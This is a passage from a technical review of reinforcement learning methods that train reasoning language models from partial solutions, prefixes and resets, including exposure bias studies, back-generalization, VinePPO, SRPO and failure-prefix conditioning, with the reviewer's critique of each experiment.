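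Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, objected that earlier tests used an informal definition of exposure bias, and they adopted a precise one from imitation learning. They gave GPT-2 (117 million parameters) the first 50 tokens of 20,000 Wikipedia passages and had it continue each one up to a length of 512 tokens. A copy of GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia served as the expert. The error at each token is the KL divergence between the expert's next-token probabilities and GPT-2's. Excess error is the percentage by which GPT-2's total error on its own text exceeds what the total would be if it did as well there as on human text.

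| How GPT-2 picks tokens | Excess error | Repeated four-token sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search (keeps the five most probable partial texts) | 70% | 81% |
| Always the most probable token | 61% | 90% |
| Nucleus sampling | 49% | 22% |
| Ordinary sampling | 39% | 19% |
| Sampling with improbable tokens made likelier | 25% | 16% |

In the human text, 3% of four-token sequences were repeats.

Arora and colleagues found that total error grew nearly quadratically with length, as the worst-case bound for behavioural cloning allows. But over 512 tokens they measured only 1.25 to 1.7 times the error expected if errors did not accumulate, while the bound allows 512 times.

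In one row of the table, making improbable tokens likelier produced the lowest excess error, even though it makes the text more random. Error here means disagreement between two closely related models, which may well agree on how to continue nonsense. The figures probably reflect how often the text gets stuck in loops more than its quality.

The two sets of results can be reconciled. In Arora and colleagues' plot, excess error grows roughly in proportion to length, so an excess of 39% at 512 tokens would be about 8% at 100 tokens, the length of the longest prefixes that He and colleagues tried. Exposure bias therefore seems to have been mild in short texts by older models, and worse in long or unfamiliar texts. Both of these conditions apply to reasoning models, which write thousands of tokens about problems that are hard for them.

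### Do newer models repeat their own mistakes?

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) tested much larger models on a task that needs no planning. The prompt lists common five-letter words, each with a number from −99 to 99. Each turn, the user names one word and the model adds its number to a running total. Most of the models got the first turn right almost every time, but even Qwen3-32B, the best in this first experiment, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without an error.

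To separate the effect of mistakes from the effect of length, the researchers rewrote the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier totals was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted an answer as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong.

Accuracy still fell as the share of earlier errors rose. Even models with more than 200 billion parameters, including Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3, which were almost perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, got worse when the history contained errors. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this happens because pretraining teaches models to predict the most likely continuation, and after a long run of wrong totals, another wrong total is likely.

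Qwen3 models that reason before answering did not have this problem. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues give two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may have taught these models to aim for the correct answer instead of continuing the pattern, or the models may be unaffected because the conversation keeps their earlier answers but drops the reasoning behind them, so they reason afresh at each turn.

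Each reason has some support. Asking ordinary models to write out their working did not remove the effect, which suggests that the training matters. The fresh start also seems to matter, because deleting earlier turns from the conversation reduced the effect in ordinary models.

If the training is responsible for the result, a reasoning model might also recover from its own bad opening within a single solution. The result is weak evidence for this if the fresh start is responsible, because the model's earlier reasoning stays in its context throughout a solution. In safety experiments by Peng and colleagues, a model learned to correct flawed openings, which suggests that recovery can at least be trained, though good prefixes give less practice at it.

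### Training only on prefixed problems

A model that can continue its own text well still has to begin well. The main experiments with PrefixRL and POPE cannot show whether practice after a prefix teaches this, because the models also practiced beginnings directly. A quarter of the problems in PrefixRL and half of the hard problems in POPE had no prefix.

Setlur and colleagues therefore also ran reinforcement learning on prefixed problems only. They cut each stored solution at a point within a fixed range, such as its later part, and tested the model at every prefix length, including zero. Accuracy rose first for prefixes close to the trained lengths, then for shorter ones, and eventually for problems with no prefix. A reverse curriculum follows the same order, although here the range of starting points stayed fixed. Setlur and colleagues call this effect back-generalization.

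When the band contained only very long prefixes, the improvement took much longer to reach the bare problem, but it was measurable after 800 training steps. When the Llama model trained on long prefixes from Qwen instead, improvement on short prefixes and bare problems was still limited after 800 steps. Training on Qwen's prefixes also worked when they covered a broader range of lengths.

Part of the gain might come from memorised answers. The model trains on the same problems many times and is rewarded for the final answer, so it could learn that answer and give it with or without a prefix. The improvement on new competition problems reported earlier suggests that memorisation isn't the whole explanation, but that training included problems without prefixes. Testing the prefix-only models on new problems would show whether they learned more than the answers.

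### Does the model learn to write the prefix?

Setlur and colleagues tested whether back-generalization is an indirect form of imitation, in which practice after a prefix teaches the model to reproduce the prefix. They trained on two hard problems separately, each time with prefixes covering at least 40% of a single stored solution. They counted keywords that marked a particular strategy, both in the model's continuations and in the early part of its solutions to the problem without a prefix.

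For one problem, more than half of the prefixes mentioned the Erdős–Gallai theorem, which determines whether a network can have a given number of connections at each node. At first, the model mentioned the theorem in nearly 90% of its continuations. That share fell steadily during training, while the model made more use of a strategy involving "Dirichlet Theorem", which it had initially used less than 2% of the time. The same shifts appeared in its solutions to the problem without a prefix, on which it had never trained.

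In the other problem, fewer than one prefix in ten contained the keyword, and the keyword's frequency in responses written with a prefix again rose and fell with its frequency in responses written without one. The model also dropped an approach suggested in the prefix, even when it started without a prefix, so it was not simply copying. This evidence covers only two problems, and a keyword is a rough sign of a strategy, since a model can name a theorem without using it.

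### A different problem as the prefix

A third experiment replaced the partial solution with another problem and its full solution. In one problem, each of 300 people has at most $k-1$ friends, and the task is to find the smallest $k$ for which it might be impossible to add friendships until everyone has exactly $k$. In a related problem, the task is to find how many games each team in a league of 30 must play if all teams play the same number. Both problems are about networks in which every point needs the same number of connections. An unrelated problem about projecting a sphere served as a control.

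Setlur and colleagues trained the model to solve the league problem with the friendship problem and its solution in the prompt. Its pass@4 on the league problem reached 63%, compared with 18% after ordinary reinforcement learning on that problem alone. If attempts are independent, these figures correspond to success rates of about 22% and 5% per attempt. The model also reached a pass@4 of 60% on the friendship problem by itself, which it had seen only as context. With an unrelated problem in the prompt, the results were about the same as with ordinary training.

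Again, the model did not learn the supplied text. The stored friendship solution was barely more probable after training than before, and the model tended to reach the answer by a different route. The answer alone may still have leaked, because a response that repeated "151" from the worked example and then solved the league problem would be rewarded for every token, including "151".

The comparison does not quite show that back-generalization can be stronger than ordinary transfer between problems, as Setlur and colleagues conclude. Ordinary training transferred little from the league problem to the friendship problem, but it had also taught the model little about the league problem. A fairer test would continue ordinary training until pass@4 on the league problem also reached 63%, and then compare scores on the friendship problem. The experiment does show that a related example helped training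 get started, and that the model could use the resulting skill without the example in view.

It is also unclear how hard these problems were for the model at the start. The main text gives a starting pass@32 below 1% on all three, but the appendix gives pass@16 values between 0.063 and 0.119. These figures agree only if the appendix values are percentages. If they are fractions, the model already solved each problem once in every 125 to 250 attempts.

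### What could a lookup table learn?

Suppose a learner with a separate table entry for every state practises the 20-press lock only from the halfway point, with the first ten presses already correct. It masters the last ten presses, but its table entries for the earlier states don't change, so when it starts from the beginning it still presses at random until it is halfway. It now opens the lock once in 1,024 attempts instead of about once in a million, because it needs luck only for the first ten presses.

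Stitching combines an old beginning with a newly learned ending. A tabular learner can therefore become more successful when it starts from the beginning, even though its behaviour there cannot change.

For long texts, a tabular learner loses even the gain in success, because each table entry applies only to exactly the same tokens. If a model gives each token of a 1,000-token prefix a probability of 80%, it writes that prefix about once in $10^{97}$ attempts, so a tabular learner would practically never use what it had learned. It also cannot change its strategy in the early, untrained parts of a solution. Back-generalization therefore has to come from the network treating different texts as similar, and how it does this is an open question.

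### The stitching account

Qu and colleagues start from the lock-like picture but define a state more loosely. In their account, a prefix takes the model to a good intermediate state, and successful attempts from there teach it how to finish. On the bare problem, the model then only has to reach one of these states by itself. Once it does, it succeeds, and training reinforces the opening that led there.

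A model has almost no chance of writing exactly the same prefix on its own, so this explanation of carry-over depends on the tendency of reasoning models to go back over their prefix. When a model does this, it earns reward from positions similar to those it reaches without a prefix. To use what it learned, it then only has to get close to one of those positions on its own.

When they modified the instruction to tell the model not to go back over the prefix, results improved with a prefix and worsened without one, as this account predicts.

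Qu and colleagues also compared solutions to one problem given without guidance. The model trained with the normal instruction reused several ideas from the guided attempts, such as looking at the largest element of a set and trying extreme cases, while the one trained with the modified instruction took a different approach and showed little sign of those ideas.

Ray interference could also explain this result. The modified instruction made guided problems easier, so in the mixed training they may have dominated the updates and slowed learning on the unguided ones. That could happen even if going back over the prefix did not itself help.

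Half of POPE's training mix is bare problems, and the stitching account depends on them. In its last step, training reinforces an unaided opening that led to success, which requires unaided attempts. But when Setlur and colleagues trained only with prefixes, accuracy on bare problems still rose. At least in that experiment, training on attempts after a prefix must have changed the openings directly.

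### The shared-representation account

Setlur and colleagues explain this by the network's internal representations, the patterns of activity from which it computes the next token. Two different texts can produce similar patterns if they leave the model at a similar point in the problem. An update that makes a strategy more probable after one text then makes it more probable after the other. This would explain why a strategy's probabilities with and without a prefix rise and fall together, and why a related example helps while an unrelated one does not. If the prefix's wording produces patterns unlike those of the model's own writing, it would also explain why the model remains unlikely to write the prefix word for word.

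The researchers call this speculation, and they also suggest that backtracking plays a part by taking a model from a late position to a pattern typical of an early one. Qu and colleagues mention internal representations. The accounts differ on whether backtracking is necessary. If it is, a model that never backtracks should gain little on problems without a prefix, and a model that restates more should gain more. If similar representations are enough, a model that never backtracks should also improve, most of all where the network represents a problem similarly with and without the prefix.

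Chang and colleagues' summarization results are relevant here, although the experiments weren't designed to test this question. Training the model to finish human summaries also improved the summaries it wrote from scratch, and at 53 tokens these were too short for it to backtrack. If the model learned to begin summaries differently, the improvement favours the explanation that shared representations carried the learning over. But the model may instead have kept its old openings and written better endings, which could improve a summary because its quality doesn't depend on a decisive step in the opening.

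Several experiments could separate the accounts more cleanly:

- **Forbid restating in prefix-only training.** With no bare problems in the mixture, interference between the two kinds of problem could not explain a loss of transfer. If accuracy on bare problems still rose as fast, going back over the prefix would be unnecessary.
- **Let the model restate the prefix, but mask those passages in the update.** If the transfer vanished, the model must have been learning its openings from the passages in which it went back. If it survived, updates to other parts of the response would be enough. Somebody would have to decide which passages count as restating, which is harder than masking a prefix of known length.
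- **Swap the openings.** As with DR-PO and PPO, each model could finish the other's openings. Pure stitching predicts that only the endings have improved, so the original model should gain nothing from the trained model's openings.

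## When is the model's own text a better place to reset to?

What a model learns from continuing dataset prefixes may not carry over to continuing its own text. This is less of a worry if training resets to text the model wrote itself, because the model will meet similar text in use. As with dataset prefixes, training cuts a saved attempt at some point and has the model continue from there. However, the model's attempts contain only what it can already write. In the 20-press lock, a model that guesses almost never produces the 19 correct presses that a dataset prefix would supply at once.

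Resets to the model's own text are therefore a poor way to find a first reward. They are more useful for working out which steps of an attempt helped or hurt, and for practising recovery from mistakes.

### Measuring what a step is worth

GRPO gives every token of an attempt the same advantage, so if a correct solution contains unnecessary steps, training reinforces those too. PPO's value network is supposed to distinguish good steps from bad ones, but Kazemnejad and colleagues found that it does this badly. When they sampled five possible next steps from the same point in a solution, the network gave the best one the highest value only slightly more often than chance for most of training.

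VinePPO replaces PPO's value network with resets. At the start of each reasoning step, it samples nine continuations from the current policy and uses their average reward as the estimated value of that point. If three of the nine continuations from the start of a step succeed, and six of the nine from its end do, every token in the step gets an advantage of 1/3. VinePPO uses the continuations only to estimate these values and trains on the original attempt.

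This is the control run suggested earlier for DR-PO, but on mathematics instead of summaries. Every attempt that VinePPO trains on begins at the prompt, so its gains over PPO come from better credit assignment and not from easier starting points. With VinePPO, a 1.1-billion-parameter model matched PPO's best accuracy in a ninth of the updates and a third of the time. A 7-billion-parameter model did so with 2.8 times fewer updates and 1.5 times faster. The time savings are smaller because the extra continuations made each update up to five times slower for the small model and up to twice as slow for the large one.

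Nine continuations still give only a rough estimate. Kazemnejad and colleagues report that VinePPO's values were within 0.05 of a much more careful estimate for 70% to 90% of states. But if the true success rate is near 50%, nine continuations come that close only about a quarter of the time. Most of the accurate values must therefore belong to states where success or failure was already nearly certain. *TPPO* (2026) instead proposes improving the value network, which avoids the extra rollouts.

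### Resetting to the first mistake

Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning*, train on the new continuations as well. For each problem, their procedure is:

1. Sample attempts from the prompt until one fails. Set the failed attempt aside and collect four others as an ordinary GRPO group.
2. Cut the failed attempt just before one of its reasoning steps.
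3. Sample four continuations from the cut.
4. Compute advantages within each group of four separately, mask the prefix and update the policy.

The two versions of the method differ in where they cut. Random-Reset Policy Optimization (RRPO) picks a step at random. Self-Reset Policy Optimization (SRPO) tells the model that its answer was wrong, asks it which step contains the first mistake, and cuts just before that step.

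A theorem explains why the choice of step might matter. It calls a state improvable if the best next step would raise the expected reward by at least $\tau$ compared with the policy's average choice. Let $p$ be the share of visited states that are improvable. Samanta and colleagues compare two versions of conservative policy iteration. One resets to any visited state, and the other has an oracle that picks out the improvable ones:

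| Resets to | Rollouts needed | Guaranteed gain from one update |
|---|---|---|
| Any visited state | $N_0/(\tau^2 p^2)$ | $\tau^2 p^2/(8HR)$ |
| Improvable states only | $N_0/\tau^2$ | $\tau^2 p/(16HR)$ |

$N_0$ collects factors that are the same in both rows, $H$ is the number of steps and $R$ is the largest reward per step.

If $p = 0.1$, the oracle cuts the number of rollouts by a factor of 100. The guaranteed gain is proportional to $1/p$, which suggests a factor of 10, but the constants in the table reduce it to 5.

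Resetting to improvable states takes fewer samples because the signal there is stronger. Suppose a tenth of visited states are improvable, and the best next step gains 0.5 in those states and nothing elsewhere. Averaged over all visited states, the gain is only 0.05, and detecting a signal ten times smaller against the same noise takes 100 times as many samples. Each update can also gain more because it leaves the policy unchanged in all other states, which makes it safe to change the policy more in the improvable ones.

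The oracle has to check ten states on average to find one that is improvable. Even if a check took as much compute as a rollout, the total would still be about nine times smaller. But this reduction depends on the policy reaching improvable states reasonably often. In the lock with $\tau = 0.5$, the only improvable state for a guessing policy is the one with 19 correct presses, so the oracle would reject states from hundreds of thousands of attempts before it found one, and the theorem treats those checks as taking little compute.

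The theorem also covers a single update by a learner that can change its behaviour in some states without changing it at all in others, which a neural network cannot do. RRPO already does better than the theorem's random resets in one respect, because it only cuts attempts that failed.

### Ten benchmarks and a coding test

Samanta and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and OLMo-3-7B-Instruct on 400 olympiad problems and tested them on ten benchmarks in mathematics, science and commonsense reasoning. Against GRPO, RRPO and three other methods, SRPO had the best score on seven benchmarks with Qwen and six with OLMo. Some of the largest differences were on these three, with averages and standard deviations over three seeds:

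| Model and benchmark | Before training | GRPO | RRPO | SRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, CommonsenseQA | 65.8 | 66.1 ± 16.7 | 77.7 ± 2.3 | 80.6 ± 0.9 |
| Qwen, materials science | 30.0 | 29.4 ± 5.7 | 37.5 ± 2.9 | 39.3 ± 2.6 |
| Qwen, physics | 26.6 | 26.9 ± 6.8 | 39.8 ± 13.0 | 45.5 ± 11.8 |
| OLMo, CommonsenseQA | 72.2 | 72.3 ± 0.6 | 56.9 ± 25.7 | 74.8 ± 1.0 |
| OLMo, materials science | 44.6 | 51.3 ± 2.6 | 37.9 ± 18.9 | 55.9 ± 0.6 |
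| OLMo, physics | 45.4 | 42.3 ± 5.4 | 33.9 ± 12.1 | 54.5 ± 2.0 |

Samanta and colleagues describe RRPO as comparable to GRPO, but in these rows it is much better with Qwen and much worse with OLMo. With Qwen, random cuts were enough to get most of SRPO's lead, so finding the mistake added little. With OLMo, finding the mistake seems to have turned a loss into a gain, but RRPO's results varied too much between seeds to be sure of this from three runs.

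Oddly, the gains are also largest on subjects unlike the training problems. On other olympiad problems, Qwen scored 26.0 before training and 25.5 after SRPO. The models had to write one reasoning step at a time in a prescribed format, and part of the improvement may come from handling that format more reliably.

The coding result is cleaner. OLMo was trained on 383 medium-difficulty LiveCodeBench problems and tested on the same problems with different unit tests. SRPO reached a given pass rate two to three times faster than GRPO and ended higher, while RRPO did about as well as GRPO. Each SRPO training step took 1.5 times as long as a GRPO step, because the model has to find its mistake before the continuations can start. If the learning curves are plotted against training steps, SRPO was about 1.3 to 2 times faster in actual time.

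### How well can a model find its own mistake?

To check SRPO's cuts in the coding run, Samanta and colleagues had a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, identify the first mistake. About half the cuts came at or before that mistake. At least one of the four continuations succeeded for 28.7% of those cuts, compared with 16.3% of the cuts that came after the mistake and so left it in the prefix.

Because both rates are low, the model learned nothing from many of the resets. Depending on the point in training, all four continuations got the same result in 65% to 88% of the reset groups, compared with 31% to 66% of the ordinary groups. The problem of uniform failure returns after a reset because the method selects failed attempts, and the same policy that failed has to repair them.

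Cutting too early probably does less harm than cutting too late. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) took failed attempts by Qwen3-4B at competition problems and sampled 16 continuations from each of ten evenly spaced cuts. In the paper's examples, the model often succeeded from early cuts, but after some point in the attempt its success rate dropped sharply and stayed low.

A failed attempt can also contain progress. *Save the Good Prefix* (2026) used a separate model, which scores individual steps, to find the correct opening steps of wrong answers. On some competition problems, continuing from these prefixes produced correct solutions where 32 ordinary attempts had produced none. But the comparison allows many more attempts from the prefixes. If each of the 32 failed attempts supplied a prefix and each prefix got 32 continuations, there were 1,024 continuations against 32 ordinary attempts.

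How much this helps depends on how well the judge can identify mistakes. If a judge identified the first wrong press after every failed attempt at the lock, the learner would open it in 11 attempts on average, because ruling out one of two buttons reveals the correct one. A policy that is guessing can't judge its own presses, so it gets no such help. SRPO works only on problems where the model can recognize the bad steps it writes.

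### Earlier turns of the model's own conversations

REFUEL, the method by Gao and colleagues that resets to a random turn of the policy's own conversation, brings own-text resets to preference training. If the policy's two replies at turn $s$ are $y$ and $y'$, and the complete conversations that follow from them score $r$ and $r'$, the loss is

$$\left(\frac{1}{\eta}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y \mid s)}{\pi^t(y \mid s)} - \log\frac{\pi(y' \mid s)}{\pi^t(y' \mid s)}\right] - (r - r')\right)^2$$

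where $\pi^t$ is the policy that wrote the conversations and $\eta$ is a step size. If $y$ led to the better conversation, the update makes it more probable relative to $y'$. Both conversations share the same history, so the difference in score is an unbiased estimate of how much better the first reply was, and REFUEL needs no value network.

The 8-billion-parameter model trained by REFUEL beat a model trained with the same loss on stored histories. In five-turn conversations with a simulated user, it also overtook the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 in the last two turns. Its win rates against the original 8-billion-parameter model in those turns were 57.2% and 58.6%, compared with 53.0% and 55.4% for the larger model. The larger model was still ahead on average, with 61.2% to 56.6%.

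Using the model's own text limits what REFUEL can guarantee. Its theorem guarantees that the method can match any policy whose states the current policy also visits often enough, as measured by a coverage ratio much like the one in Kakade and Langford's bound. Stored text provides that coverage in DR-PO, but in REFUEL the policy has to provide it in every round. Gao and colleagues accept this limit, writing that policy gradient methods "cannot do strategic exploration".

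### Starting from bad reasoning on purpose

A model that already solves nearly all its training problems has the opposite difficulty. If it succeeds 99% of the time, 85% of groups of 16 attempts are entirely correct, and it learns nothing from them. In *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) make such problems useful again by starting new attempts from prefixes of the model's rare failures.

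They sampled 128 attempts at each of 7,500 mathematics problems with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and kept the 2,147 problems on which it failed between one and seven times. For each of these problems, they took one failed attempt and cut it at the point from which the model succeeded about half the time. Training on these prefixes raised average accuracy on five benchmarks from 40.6% to 44.5%, although the model was given no prefixes in the tests. Training on the same problems from the prompt reached only 40.7%, and training on the same number of new, medium-difficulty problems reached 44.0%.

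The model also became better at recovering from mistakes. Starting from the first 30% of a wrong solution lowered its accuracy by 6.5 points, compared with 12.0 for the original model. But starting from the first 30% of a correct solution raised its accuracy by only 12.1 points, compared with 20.0 for the original. The model had learned to rely less on the text it was given, even when that text was correct. Another drawback is that finding the failures took 960,000 attempts before training began.

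The bad reasoning can also come from other models, as it does in the safety training by Peng and colleagues. Their 8-billion-parameter model became safer and less likely to refuse harmless requests. It scored 91.9 for helpfulness on XSTest, a benchmark for such refusals, compared with 78.0 after the same training without prefixes. Its performance in mathematics did not decline.

Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *DenoiseRL*, compared sources of bad reasoning directly. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems and lengthened each flawed prefix as the model got better at recovering from it. Average accuracy on five benchmarks was:

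| Prefix | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (GRPO) | 39.6% |
| Wrong solutions by a 1.5-billion-parameter model | 42.2% |
| The model's own wrong solutions from before training | 40.7% |
| Random tokens | 40.5% |
| Correct solutions by the 1.5-billion-parameter model | 36.6% |

The model's own mistakes were the hardest to recover from at first, but they lost most of their effect as the model improved. The weaker model's mistakes stayed difficult for longer. This comparison is slightly biased against the model's own text, because Xu and colleagues never replaced the old mistakes with new ones. When Kim and colleagues collected new failures halfway through training, accuracy rose by another half point, while further training on the old failures didn't improve it.

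The last row concerns a different situation from PrefixRL and POPE, so it isn't evidence against them. The 1.5-billion-parameter model is weak, and its correct solutions exist only for problems it can solve. The larger model could probably solve most of those already, and starting from a correct opening leaves it even less to learn.

*Reflective Recovery* (2026) uses the same idea without reinforcement learning. It fine-tunes the model on new continuations of its own wrong beginnings and masks the beginnings so the model does not learn to repeat the mistakes.

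### Which prefix for which problem?

The model's success rate from the bare prompt is probably the best guide to which text to reset to. If the rate is close to zero, the model rarely gets any reward, so the prefix has to contain something the policy does not produce by itself, such as part of a human solution or of a correct answer from a long search. If the model succeeds sometimes, it already has the ideas it needs, and its own attempts are a better place to find the steps that separate success from failure. If the model almost always succeeds, flawed prefixes can still teach it to recover from mistakes.

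The better reset point is harder to identify for conversations and summaries, because their scores are graded rather than pass or fail. The choice probably depends mostly on whether the stored text is better than the policy's own, as the results of DR-PO and REFUEL suggest.

A problem can also move from one group to another during training. The coding method by Zhu and colleagues partly allows for this by switching between successful and failed prefixes. But it discards tasks where every attempt fails, and a dataset prefix would be most useful on those tasks.
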